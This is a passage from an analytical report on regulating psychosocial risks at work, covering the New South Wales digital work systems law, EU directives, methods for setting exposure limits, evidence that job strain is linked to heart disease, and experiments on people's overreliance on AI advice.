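The Act doesn't define "excessive" or "unreasonable". Mallesons suggests that employers look to existing codes of practice on psychosocial hazards and fatigue, which is sensible but leaves much open to dispute. But employers must consider a metric even if nobody has shown that it made a worker ill. Discrimination is an odd item on the list, since it is already unlawful whether or not it harms anyone's health.

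Mallesons also reports that many commentators thought the new duties unnecessary because the existing one was already broad enough. The state's treasurer gave a similar explanation for the government, telling the upper house that the bill would "put beyond doubt" that safety law covers digital systems. If both are right, the new clauses mainly prevent employers from arguing in court that the existing duty doesn't cover these systems. That has some value for diffuse harms, which employers can dispute on more grounds than a fall from a ladder.

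### Who may inspect the system

The most contested part of the Act concerns union officials' access to digital work systems. Officials can obtain a permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission to enter a workplace where they suspect a breach of safety law. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, they could already inspect any work system relevant to the suspected breach, including a digital one. The Act lets them require the employer to give "reasonable assistance" with access and inspection, because the right to inspect a digital system is of little use to an official who can't log in.

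This power could help with a problem that weakened the Hamburg works council's case, where nobody knew who used ChatGPT or how often. With an employer's help, an inspector could see how many letters the assistant drafts each day and how quickly handlers approve them. But the inspector must first suspect a breach, which is hard without some evidence of one. The power would also help little where employees use private accounts, because the employer has no records to show.

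Business groups objected strongly. Business NSW's *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026), published two days before the final vote, warned that union officials could access AI tools, scheduling software and company emails. The version of the bill that the lower house had passed five days earlier no longer mentioned software, which weakened the point about emails. The point still had some basis, since Mallesons still considers the reach of the definition a key issue. A log of an employee's conversations with an AI assistant could be at least as private as email, particularly if the employee confides in it.

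Under the final Act, the official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, and the employer need not help if doing so would break another law. A company that refuses without such a reason faces a fine of up to A$66,770. The power also depends on guidelines from SafeWork NSW, which must consult the public before issuing them.

According to SafeWork NSW's summary, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, only the provisions for preparing the guidelines took effect on assent. The two duties and the new inspection power will start on a date the government chooses, at least one month after the guidelines are published. As of mid-2026, SafeWork NSW was still planning its consultation rounds. Some legal commentary, including True's, describes the duties as if they already applied. The opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the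 next state election, due in March 2027.

### Does the Act cover an assistant that people choose to use?

A chat assistant is artificial intelligence, so it meets the definition of a digital work system, but section 21A applies only to the allocation of work. A manager who asks the assistant to divide the morning's claims among the team is allocating work "using" a digital work system, and has to consider the four listed risks. The section does not apply when a handler asks the same assistant to summarise a policy, because the handler is using it to do work that someone else has assigned.

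Section 19(3)(c1) is broader, but it refers to the use of a system "by the business or undertaking". An assistant that the insurer buys and installs would surely qualify, even if each handler decides when to open it. Private accounts like those in Hamburg are harder to classify. The Hamburg employer encouraged people to use ChatGPT for their work, and a business can act only through its staff, so a court might well treat this as use by the business. Or it might decide that a tool the employer neither pays for nor controls belongs to the employee. No court has ruled on this, because the clause isn't in force.

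| Situation in the insurance office | Use of a system, s 19(3)(c1) | Allocation of work, s 21A |
|---|---|---|
| Software assigns claims to each handler | Covered | Covered |
| A manager uses a chat assistant to divide up the claims | Covered | Must consider the four risks |
| The firm supplies an assistant for handlers to use as they like | Covered | Not covered |
| Handlers use private accounts with the firm's approval | Unclear | Not covered |

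One common arrangement does not fit neatly into any one column. A manager doubles the daily quota because everybody now drafts with the assistant, so the assistant has caused the extra work but hasn't allocated it. Section 21A does not apply if the manager simply announces the new quota at a meeting, but it does apply to case-management software that then allocates the larger number of claims, and the employer would have to consider whether the workload is excessive.

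The gap may not matter much, because the psychosocial regulations already cover an excessive quota, whatever its source. Safe Work Australia says the duties apply whether or not the risk comes from AI. Even the private accounts would be relevant to an employer's older duty to provide a safe system of work. The words "health and safety", which appear in all of these provisions, are a more serious obstacle for the three harms. Severe emotional dependence could be a health problem, and overreliance can be dangerous in some jobs, but a lost skill falls outside these words, much as it does under the American Act.

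Safe Work Australia's national guidance comes a little closer to everyday AI use. It warns that automation may take away the most stimulating tasks, such as technical or creative ones, and leave a job with low cognitive demands. It also mentions workers who are responsible for the answers of generative AI chatbots that they cannot fully control, a description that fits the handler who signs off the assistant's letters well. The guidance does not list emotional dependence, and it mentions over-reliance only in the narrow sense of trusting technology to spot hazards, such as when a driver ignores his own tiredness because the fatigue detector has not gone off.

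The same guidance lists a benefit beside nearly every risk. Automating routine tasks, for example, may reduce the demands on workers, or it may leave them with only the tasks that require long concentration. The guidance doesn't estimate how often either happens. Its examples are enough for an employer to identify automation as a possible hazard, which is all the Australian rules require at the first stage, but they don't show whether automation helps or harms workers in the employer's own claims department.

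### The European Union's general duty

EU law reaches a similar position with less explicit wording. Framework Directive 89/391/EEC, adopted in 1989, requires employers to assess and prevent risks to workers' health and safety. *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), says the directive covers psychosocial risks "only indirectly and by interpretation". Member states must write the directive's requirements into their own law. Germany's law also refers expressly to psychological load, while Ireland relies on non-binding guidance for psychosocial risks.

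The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2001, in case C-49/00, that employers must assess all risks to health and safety, and that these risks keep changing as working conditions and scientific research develop. The Commission had sued Italy, partly because Italian law expressly required employers to assess only particular risks, such as those from work equipment, chemicals and the layout of the workplace. The directive mentions these as examples.

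Under the second part of that reasoning, once research begins to show that a certain way of working with chatbots makes people ill, employers have to include it in their assessments without waiting for a new directive. But the case was about the wording of Italian legislation. The court did not say how much research is needed before a suspected hazard counts as a risk, or how deeply an employer has to investigate a hazard that scientists have barely studied.

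Some narrower EU laws also touch on the subject. EPRS's *Psychosocial risks, stress and mental health at work* (2026) notes that the Display Screen Equipment Directive mentions mental stress and the Working Time Directive mentions heavy mental strain. The Display Screen Equipment Directive, which dates from 1990, requires employers to analyse computer workstations for problems of mental stress. Its annex requires software to suit the task and employers to apply the principles of software ergonomics. A handler at the insurance office who has to check fluent but unreliable text all day could reasonably complain on those grounds. However, the directive's drafters had early computer screens in mind, and the Commission plans to revise it.

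The closest EU equivalent to the New South Wales Act is Article 12 of the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. It applies to digital labour platforms, such as companies that run food delivery apps. Platforms must evaluate the risks that their automated monitoring and decision-making systems pose to workers' safety and health, expressly including psychosocial risks. They must check whether their safeguards are adequate and introduce preventive measures. Article 12 also prohibits platforms from using these systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endanger their physical or mental health.

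The platform must therefore act even if no courier has fallen ill. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive would not help the claims handlers, because they have an ordinary employer and their assistant neither monitors them nor makes decisions about them. Like those in New South Wales, the EU's lawmakers said much less about the tools workers use than about the systems that manage them.

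A legislature that wants an enforceable rule has decent reasons to start with apps that set couriers' routes rather than with AI assistants that employees choose to use. A routing app affects every courier on every shift, and the company that runs it keeps records of what it does and can change it. With a voluntary assistant, exposure varies from person to person, an outside provider may hold the records, and the employee's own habits are part of the cause.

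### Parliament asks for a new law

On 6 October 2026, the European Parliament voted for binding EU rules on psychosocial risks at work. The vote was 413 to 210, with 29 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks*, 2026). Members want employers to be explicitly obliged to protect mental and physical health, and they want the Commission and the member states to recognise that psychosocial risks at work can cause occupational diseases. The demands also include risk assessments before major reorganisations of work and limits on algorithmic surveillance (Erne, *Burnout*, 2026).

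In its report, Parliament formally asks the Commission to propose EU legislation on this, which only the Commission can do. The vote itself did not create any law. Williams Jimenez (2026), in *Parliament Has Spoken*, notes that the Commission has three months to reply, until early January 2027.

The final text was also milder than the version Parliament's employment committee had approved in September. In it, Parliament asked for an impact assessment before any proposal and left out a legal presumption that damage to a worker's health is work-related. The presumption would have mattered a great deal for diffuse harms, because whoever carries the burden of proof in such cases is likely to lose. A depressed claims handler can rarely prove that the job caused the illness. With the presumption, the employer would have had to prove that it didn't, which is just as hard. This helps explain why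 employers fought the presumption and its supporters wanted it.

The Commission has been preparing a "quality jobs act" for the end of 2026, and has consulted employers' organisations and trade unions on measures that range from guidance to legislation. One intermediate option is to revise the directives on workplaces and display screens. This would be quicker to explain to employers than a new directive, because they already have to assess computer workstations, but rules on bullying or excessive hours would not fit well in those directives. By late October 2026, the Commission had not published the act, and Williams Jimenez thought it might still quietly leave out psychosocial risks.

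### Is there enough evidence for new rules?

Erne reports that BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, and others wanted Parliament to delete every reference to new legislation. In a joint statement before the vote, summarised by Williams Jimenez, they argued that the existing directive is adequate and that governments should focus on enforcement, practical guidance and agreements with unions. They warned that compulsory action plans, reporting duties and presumptions about causation would add paperwork without enough evidence that workers' mental health would improve.

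Supporters often answer with figures on how common the problem is. In a 2025 EU-OSHA survey, 29% of workers reported stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by their work. Erne cites research showing that the share of workers exposed to high work intensity rose from 27% in 2015 to around 40% in 2021. That comparison needs some caution because interviewers surveyed workers face to face in 2015 but by telephone, during the pandemic, in 2021. Even so, the figures strongly suggest that many people find their work a strain.

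But the employers can accept all of this and still object. The survey figures concern L, the size of the loss in the formula C/(s × L), while the employers dispute s, the share of that loss a new rule would prevent. If a directive only improved the paperwork for action plans, s would be near zero, and evidence about stress could not justify the directive.

Williams Jimenez answers this more directly. He cites two reviews in which member states compared their experience for the Commission. Some governments considered general safety duties insufficient for psychosocial risks, and the reviews also concluded that legislation needs enforcement. The first finding supports a new law, though it reflects officials' opinions rather than outcomes for workers. The second partly supports the employers' position, since they also want better enforcement. To limit costs for small firms, he proposes simpler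 tools, lighter record-keeping and advice before penalties, but no exemption.

Some evidence suggests that specific legislation changes what employers do. *The impact of national legislation on psychosocial risks* (Jain, Torres, Teoh and Leka, 2022) compared European countries using large surveys of workplaces and workers. More organisations had an action plan for work-related stress in countries with specific legislation on it. This fits with EU-OSHA's workplace surveys, in which managers most often name legal obligations as their reason for dealing with health and safety.

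The comparison doesn't show that the laws caused the planning, because countries with strong unions and well-funded inspectorates may be more likely both to pass such laws and to have firms that plan for stress anyway. An action plan also doesn't guarantee better conditions, since a firm can have one on file and still give its handlers two minutes a letter.

A before-and-after comparison within one place would be more convincing, and Australia could provide one. Victoria's government plans to review its regulations after five years because it decided that less than a year of data would be too little to judge them. Five years is reasonable for a harm that develops slowly, but the government dropped the six-monthly complaint reports, which would have been some of the most useful data for the review. New South Wales has also promised to review its Act, including any adverse effects, but the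 main duties must come into force first.

The evidence on AI is thinner still. Williams Jimenez cites recent work by the ILO and the European Trade Union Institute that finds gaps in regulation and growing problems linked to digitalisation. In EU-OSHA's 2025 survey, 48% of workers said that digital tools set the pace of their work, 30% that the tools left them working in isolation, and 28% that they increased the workload. But "digital tools" covers everything from email to warehouse scanners, so these figures support rules on pace and workload much better than rules on chatbots.

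Parliament's request reflects this. According to Williams Jimenez, employers should have to assess workload, working time, autonomy and the clarity of people's roles. An assessor using that list in the insurance office would quickly find the two-minute quota and might notice that handlers are responsible for letters they didn't write. The assessor would have no particular reason to ask whether a trainee could write a letter unaided, or whom the handlers talk to when they are upset.

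## How much psychosocial exposure is too much?

For most psychosocial hazards, nobody knows how much exposure is too much, and no law sets a number. EU law specifies what an employer must do if the noise at a metal press averages 85 decibels over a working day, but an employer whose claims handlers score 65 out of 100 for workload has to decide for itself whether that is a problem. The several ways of deciding can lead to different conclusions about the same office, and none of them yet works for reliance on AI. Research on job strain and heart disease, which began in the 1970s, shows how long it can take to find out whether a psychosocial hazard makes people ill.

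### How noise and chemicals get their limits

The European Union's *Directive 2003/10/EC* (2003) sets three exposure limits for noise, measured in decibels adjusted for human hearing and averaged over an eight-hour day.

| Noise level | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Above 80 | Offer ear protection and train staff about the risk |
| Above 85 | Make every effort to ensure that staff wear the protection, put up signs, and carry out a programme to reduce the noise |
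| Above 87 at the ear, allowing for protection | Reduce the exposure immediately, find out why it happened and prevent it from happening again |

Employers must also keep the risk from noise to a minimum at any level, even below 80 decibels. The three levels determine when specific duties begin. European Union lawmakers wrote in the preamble that measured values should be "decisive" for this, so an inspector with a sound meter does not have to show that anyone's hearing has suffered.

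NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), from the US government's research institute for workplace safety, estimates that 8% of people who work in 85-decibel noise for 40 years will develop hearing loss because of it. At 90 decibels, the limit OSHA was enforcing at the time, the figure is 25%. NIOSH also halves the permitted exposure time for every 3 extra decibels, while OSHA halved it for every 5. At 95 decibels, a worker could therefore stay for about 48 minutes a day under NIOSH's recommendation and four hours under OSHA's rule. Even when research shows how hearing loss rises with noise, someone still has to decide how much hearing loss to accept.

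Chemical limits also combine research with judgement. *The Governance Gap in Psychosocial Risk Evaluation* (Metzler, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes how expert committees review the evidence on dose and harm, then apply "assessment factors" to allow for gaps in the data and for workers who are more sensitive than average. In an invented example, the highest dose at which rats show no harmful effect is 100 milligrams per cubic metre of air. A committee might divide this by 5 because people may be more sensitive than rats, then by 4 to protect more sensitive workers, which gives a limit of 5 milligrams per cubic metre. Committees also consider cost and technical feasibility, and they publish their reasons, so anyone who disagrees with a factor can object.

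### What a workload score lacks

A workload score comes from a questionnaire such as the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ), one of the most widely used. Metzler and colleagues point out that a score of 65 on its workload scale does not have the regulatory weight of a noise level of 85 decibels.

Measurement is part of the problem. Two sound meters beside the same press should give the same reading, but two handlers with the same forty files may rate their workload differently because one has more experience or slept badly. The scales may also overlap more than their names suggest. *Short on Distinction*, a comparison of several questionnaires, found strong correlations between scales that are supposed to measure different things. This may be because unhappy respondents rate everything badly.

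The bigger problem is that nobody can say how many more people fall ill at a workload score of 65 than at 55, whereas NIOSH can estimate how many more workers lose hearing at 90 decibels than at 85. A committee setting a workload limit would therefore have no dose-response curve to base it on.

Diebig and Angerer (2020), in *Description and application of a method to quantify criterion-related cut-off values*, tried to derive a workload threshold from data on depression. In Germany, 229 people answered questionnaires about their working conditions and depression. The workload score that best separated the 18% classed as depressed from the rest was 17.5, on a scale from 4 to 20. This threshold identified 32% of the depressed participants and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. Among 1,000 similar workers, 180 of them depressed, it would identify about 58 of the depressed workers and wrongly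 flag about 90 others. A lower threshold of 15.5 would identify 108 but wrongly flag 369.

In a second sample of 295 people, those above the thresholds did report more symptoms of depression. But a test that misses two-thirds of the depressed workers is too crude to decide whether an employer has broken the law, and depression may itself have made the workload seem heavier. The scale for awkward or unreliable software, the questionnaire's closest measure of AI, did about as well as guessing. Even a more accurate threshold would mark the point where harm has already occurred, as Metzler and colleagues note, whereas a noise limit is meant to prevent harm.

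### One survey, three answers

Without an agreed limit, employers need another way to turn scores into a finding of risk. Metzler and colleagues distinguish three, which they call predictive, normative and weighted. Suppose the insurance office surveys 200 employees about exhaustion and about three hazards, each scored from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The reference score for each hazard is its average in comparable offices. A correlation of 0 means a hazard and exhaustion are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

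| Hazard | Correlation with exhaustion | Mean score | Reference score | Squared correlation × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.45 | 30 | 35 | 6.1 |
| Isolation | 0.35 | 60 | 62 | 7.4 |
| Low job control | 0.20 | 55 | 40 | 2.2 |

The predictive method assumes that risk rises with exposure, and it ranks hazards by how well they predict ill health. An assessor using it would start with workload, which has the strongest correlation with exhaustion, even though the average workload is low and slightly better than at other firms. This can reveal a local problem that a comparison with other firms would miss. However, the method doesn't set a point at which a hazard becomes unacceptable, since nearly every hazard contributes something to ill health. It also needs health data, and the ranking may change if the assessor looks at sickness absence instead of exhaustion. Some of the correlation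 may also arise because the same workload feels heavier to someone who is already exhausted.

Under the normative method, a hazard counts as a risk if it is worse than some standard, usually the average for the occupation or industry. Job control is 15 points worse than its reference score, while workload and isolation are slightly better than theirs, so only low job control counts as a risk. This method is the most like a noise limit and the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a score is over the line. But the average may itself be unhealthy. If claims handlers everywhere are isolated, an office with an isolation score of 60 passes. The cutoff also treats nearly identical scores differently, since a job control score of 41 would require action and 39 would not. Reference scores also suit some hazards better than others. Metzler and colleagues cite a study in which people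 in similar jobs rated leadership and role conflicts fairly consistently, but social relations much less so.

The weighted method multiplies how common a hazard is by how much harm it does. The version used here, which Clarke and Cooper proposed in 2000, uses the mean score for how common the hazard is and the squared correlation for the harm. For isolation, that gives 0.35² × 60 = 7.4. Isolation ranks first because it is twice as common as workload and almost as closely related to exhaustion. The calculation is simple enough for a small firm, but it too produces only a ranking, and neither 7.4 nor 2.2 shows whether the employer has to act. The ranking is also unstable because, with 200 respondents, sampling error in the correlation alone could put isolation anywhere from about 3 to 13 and workload from about 3 to 9.

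Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. If two of the 200 employees scored 100 on some hazard and everyone else scored 0, the mean would be 1, and the weighted score could not exceed 1 however severely those two were harmed.

The choice of method affects which measure the office takes. It might hire more handlers to reduce the workload, let handlers choose the order of their files to give them more control, or bring them together more often to reduce isolation. An employer that sees the results before choosing a method can pick whichever one supports the cheapest measure. Methods also give different results on real surveys. In *Better safe than sorry*, Metzler, von Groeling-Müller and Bellingrath (2019) applied four methods to a survey of 549 blast-furnace workers at a German steel company, and the methods differed substantially in the risks they identified. The researchers considered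 Clarke and Cooper's formula the most promising.

German law limits this kind of picking and choosing by requiring the employer and works council to agree in advance on how to grade hazards. For other countries, Metzler and colleagues (2026) recommend that employers state which method they used and why, and that inspectors learn to judge the explanation. They also suggest combining two of the methods, using minimum standards to decide which hazards require action and a weighted ranking to decide which to tackle first. If industry averages served as the minimum standards, the insurance office would have to act only on job control, the hazard with the weakest link to exhaustion. The combination would therefore need better minimum standards.

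### Adding reliance on AI

Suppose the office also asks its staff, in a separate anonymous poll, how much they rely on the AI assistant, and the average answer is 80 out of 100. The office can't match these anonymous answers to the exhaustion scores, and no comparable office has asked the same question. Reliance on AI has the highest score of any item, but no method can classify it.

The predictive method needs the missing correlation. So does the weighted method, and its result could be almost anything:

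| Assumed correlation with exhaustion | Weighted score | Rank among the four hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | Last |
| 0.30 | 7.2 | Second, just behind isolation |
| 0.50 | 20.0 | First |
| −0.40 | 12.8 | First |

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. A negative correlation would mean that people who rely more on AI are less exhausted. Squaring it removes the minus sign, so a possible benefit would rank as the top hazard unless the assessor noticed.

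The normative method fails for a different reason, which is that the reference score would show only how much other offices use AI. Reliance on AI would count as a risk if that score were 60 but not if it were 90.

Using the same cut-off for every scale, say 50, would avoid these difficulties but is hard to justify. *Applying risk matrices for assessing the risk of psychosocial hazards at work* (2022) points out that different hazards probably become harmful at different levels. A cut-off of 50 would class reliance on AI as a risk, along with isolation and low job control, but a reliance score of 80 may be sensible if the assistant is usually right and the handlers check the difficult cases.

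Matching the poll to the exhaustion scores would show whether the two are correlated, but the main worry about relying on AI is its effect on skill, not exhaustion. A handler who uses the assistant for everything might feel well rested and still be unable to write a refusal letter without it. The assessor would need to test that skill directly, and the VBG review notes a lack of validated measures for AI at work.

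Metzler and colleagues also conclude that none of the three methods has an established evidence base for new hazards from AI and other digital technology. Researchers lack the long-term data needed for predictions, nobody has developed benchmarks, and there are no validated estimates of how severe the harm is.

### What mature evidence looks like

Job strain, a concept Robert Karasek introduced in 1979, is the most thoroughly studied psychosocial hazard in heart disease research. *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* (Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory that high psychological demands damage health when people also have little control over their work. A claims handler with a tight quota and a fixed procedure has job strain, while her manager may be just as busy but can decide what to postpone.

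Showing that job strain causes heart disease takes more than showing that the two occur together. In 1965, the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal:

- strength, or how much more common the disease is among exposed people
- consistency between studies
- specificity, or whether the exposure is linked to a particular disease
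- whether the exposure came first
- whether more exposure goes with more disease
- a plausible mechanism
- coherence with what else is known about the disease
- experiments, such as removing the exposure
- analogy with similar causes

Hill's list helps explain why researchers designed their studies as they did, though he did not intend it as a pass-or-fail test.

To establish that job strain came before heart disease, Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues (2012), in *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease*, pooled 13 European studies of employed people who had no heart disease when they answered questions about their work. The studies began between 1985 and 2006 and followed people for 7.5 years on average. Of the 197,473 participants, 15% had job strain, and 2,358 had a first heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. The researchers decided how to measure strain before they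 saw the medical data, so they could not adjust the measure to get a stronger result. When they excluded heart disease that occurred in the first three or five years, in case undiagnosed illness had affected people's work or how they described it, the association between job strain and heart disease became slightly stronger.

Overall, the hazard ratio was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.37), which means that people with job strain developed heart disease at a rate 23% higher than other people of the same age and sex. Hill gave more weight to strong associations because a small one can easily come from another difference between the groups. His examples included smokers, who died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. When Kivimäki and colleagues also adjusted for social class, the hazard ratio fell to 1.17.

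The results were consistent between men and women and varied little from study to study. But the three studies with published results gave a combined hazard ratio of 1.43, against 1.16 for the ten without. Studies with striking results were probably more likely to be published, and anyone who relied only on those three would have thought the extra risk nearly twice as large as in the full data.

Kivimäki and colleagues also calculated the share of heart disease that job strain would account for if it were a cause:

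Attributable share = f × (HR − 1) ÷ [1 + f × (HR − 1)]

Here f is the proportion of people with job strain and HR is the hazard ratio. With f = 0.153 and HR = 1.23, the share is 0.035 ÷ 1.035, or 3.4%. The paper compares this with 36% for smoking. The ILO's estimate of 840,000 deaths a year comes from the same kind of calculation, so it also assumes that the associations are causal.

A share of 3.4% would be large by OSHA's standards. About 16 in every 10,000 participants had a heart attack or died of heart disease each year. At that rate, a hazard ratio of 1.23 implies about 3.5 extra cases a year per 10,000 people with job strain, or roughly 16 per 1,000 over 45 years. This figure is crude because the risk changes with age and many of the cases would not be fatal. Even so, it is well above the one death per 1,000 that OSHA treats as clearly significant. It is harder to say whether job strain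 causes the extra cases, and Kivimäki and colleagues drew no conclusion about that.

### Why the evidence is still disputed

Later research has made the case for a causal link look weaker. *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease* (2020) followed 1.66 million Danish employees and found a hazard ratio of 1.10. People who had just escaped job strain had a 20% higher risk in the following year than people who had stayed free of it, and the increase was the same for people whose strain had just begun. Perhaps changing jobs is stressful, or perhaps people who are becoming ill move to easier work. Either way, the result gives no sign that the risk falls quickly once strain is removed.

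In July 2026, Bonde and colleagues reviewed 26 studies. Across the 21 that covered job strain, people with job strain had a 14% higher risk of heart disease. The increase was 18% in studies where workers described their own jobs, but only 6% in studies that used a job-exposure matrix, a table that assigns everyone in an occupation the same typical conditions. The uncertainty range for the 6% included no effect. People who feel unwell may describe their work more harshly, which would inflate the questionnaire results.

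The review found other weaknesses. Only the Danish study had tested whether risk rises with the amount of job strain, and more years of strain did not consistently mean more disease. Its original association also disappeared once the analysis accounted for education. Three studies tested the central idea of Karasek's theory, that high demands and low control have an extra effect in combination, and none found such an effect. Mechanisms such as higher blood pressure are plausible, but nobody has completed a large workplace trial. The authors judged the evidence for causation "limited" and thought any true effect was probably small.

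Even so, an effect could be large enough to matter. By the same crude calculation, a 6% increase would mean about 4 extra cases per 1,000 people over a working life. But a regulator would have difficulty showing that job strain is more likely than not to cause them.

Lavigne-Robichaud, Landsbergis and colleagues (2026) replied in *Job strain and ischemic heart disease* that the review probably underestimates the danger. A job-exposure matrix ignores differences between people in the same occupation, which tends to hide a real effect. The comparison group often includes people in passive jobs, with low demands and low control, who may also have a raised risk. They also cite a newer study, by some of the same researchers, that attributes 18.2% of heart disease cases to job strain, more than five times the 2012 figure.

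Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026) replied in *Lavigne-Robichaud et al* that it is too early to argue about the size of an effect that no one has shown to exist. They accept that job-exposure matrices can hide an effect but say that errors in them can also exaggerate one. Most matrices are based on questionnaires, so they are not a fully independent measure of working conditions. They think the evidence neither proves nor rules out a causal link. Their critics make a good case that 6% may be too low, but not that the link is causal.

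Even if they settled this, they still couldn't derive an exposure limit from most of these studies. In all but one of the reviewed studies, researchers split participants at the median score of their own sample. About half the participants therefore had "high" demands by definition, whether they were librarians or air traffic controllers. Researchers rarely reported the median, so nobody can translate "high" into a score such as 65.

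Research on AI has one advantage over this work, because software logs can record how often an employee uses an assistant, regardless of how the employee feels about the job. The logs can't show, though, whether the employee should have trusted the assistant's answers. A study that began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would not reach 7.5 years of follow-up, the average in Kivimäki's studies, until 2030. It might also need an enormous number of participants to detect a small effect, as the calculation in the section on US law showed.

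### Can there be an objective yardstick?

German employers have argued that the search for psychosocial limits is misguided in principle. In 2013, trade unions and opposition parties were calling for an "anti-stress regulation". The national employers' federation, BDA, rejected the idea in its guide *Die Gefährdungsbeurteilung nach dem Arbeitsschutzgesetz*, arguing that no law or regulation could set objective yardsticks that apply regardless of conditions in the individual workplace. It wanted to let employers choose their own procedure and give them practical advice instead.

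The employers are right that a single number would work badly at present. Diebig and Angerer's workload threshold missed most of the depressed participants, and the effect of a heavy workload may depend on how much support people have. A legal limit would also give people a reason to distort their answers, which are much easier to influence than a sound meter's readings. Staff who wanted more colleagues could exaggerate their workload, and managers could press them to understate it.

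But the BDA guide also tells employers to evaluate the "objective" psychological load they find. To judge a workload acceptable, an employer has to compare it with something. If there is no public standard, the employer will use a private one, perhaps without writing it down. Although the guide's argument suggests opposition to general standards, it refers employers to technical standards, including one on mental workload, and says that a firm that follows them can be assumed to have taken account of established findings.

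Noise limits and psychosocial limits also differ less than they seem to. The 85-decibel limit is objective in that everyone can measure noise the same way, but accepting an 8% risk of hearing loss was a judgment rather than a scientific finding. A psychosocial limit could be objective in the same sense if it were based on things people can count, such as hours worked or minutes per letter. Metzler and colleagues say there is already some agreement that excessive hours and extreme workloads are clear risks.

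For hazards that are harder to count, *Applying risk matrices for assessing the risk of psychosocial hazards at work* proposes a grid with three levels of likelihood and three of severity. The two levels are multiplied to give a score between 1 and 9, and action is required above a chosen value. The assessor places a hazard on the grid using odds ratios, which compare the odds of illness among people with and without the exposure. The grid addresses the main gap in the weighted method, which has no point at which action becomes compulsory. However, Metzler and colleagues note that critics object to the arbitrary categories and false precision of such grids. Someone also has to choose the score at which action begins, such as 4 or 6.

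Metzler and colleagues propose that researchers, employers, unions and regulators negotiate reference values for each sector. These values would be partly political, as chemical limits are, but the participants would at least have to give reasons for them. The employers' argument is strong against a single national limit for questionnaire scores, but much weaker against sector-specific values or a rule that employers must choose and explain their benchmark before they see the results.

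A committee for the insurance industry could start with the two-minute quota by timing how long experienced handlers need to check a letter properly and setting a minimum time per letter. It could not yet set a maximum for reliance on AI, because its members would first have to agree on what to measure.

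## What is the evidence that people rely too much on AI?

Limiting excessive reliance on AI requires a way to identify it, and psychologists have a fairly good laboratory test. They give people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and compare their answers with those of people who had no advice. When the advice is wrong, people follow it often enough to do worse than they would have done alone. In several studies, though, AI still improves their results overall. There is much less evidence from ordinary offices. Safety law also has trouble addressing this harm, because a wrong decision is not an illness.

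### Agreement is not overreliance

Suppose a claims handler working alone decides 85 of every 100 claims correctly. With an AI assistant, several things could happen (the figures are invented):

| What the handler does | Agreement with the assistant | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything from an assistant that is right 95 times | 100% | 5 | 95 |
| Rejects 3 wrong and 7 right suggestions from the same assistant | 90% | 2 | 91 |
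| Accepts everything from an assistant that is right 60 times | 100% | 40 | 60 |

Accepting every AI suggestion can lead to the fewest mistakes overall, even though it catches none of the AI's errors. A handler who rejects ten suggestions, three of them wrong and seven right, catches three errors but makes more mistakes than a colleague who accepts everything.

People do reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those. They were therefore right in at most 64% of trials, and would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

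Researchers look at whether people can tell good AI advice from bad and act on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls appropriate reliance. One measure is how often people who had the right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Another is how often people who had the wrong answer switch when the AI is right. Both measures require a record of the correct answers, which an insurance office rarely has.

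### Following a chatbot into the wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. A third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% on questions where it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when it gave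 them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. The chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The term is slightly stronger than the data support, because the experiment can't distinguish someone who read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing from someone who copied the answer without reading. The wrong answers were also the ones people tend to think of first, so the chatbot often confirmed a hunch instead of overturning a considered judgement.

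The results are also kinder to the chatbot than they look. If it had been right a share q of the time, and people had treated it the same way, their accuracy would have been:

31.5% + q × 39.5 percentage points

That is higher than 45.8% whenever q is above about 36%. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people did about 5 points better overall than people without one. This is partly because the puzzles are hard. A handler who decides 85% of claims correctly without AI could lose much more accuracy by relying on it.

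A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, accuracy under time pressure was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. A tight time limit therefore makes a good assistant very helpful and a bad answer very hard to catch. However, these people chose to use the chatbot and may differ from those who didn't.

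Following AI advice is usually sensible, which makes it hard to show that anyone relies on it too much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) avoids this problem by offering advice that was usually wrong. Access to the advice still made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when they had a financial reason to be accurate. In the insurance office, admitting uncertainty is often the right decision, because the handler can pass a difficult claim to a specialist.

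### Do professionals catch the errors?

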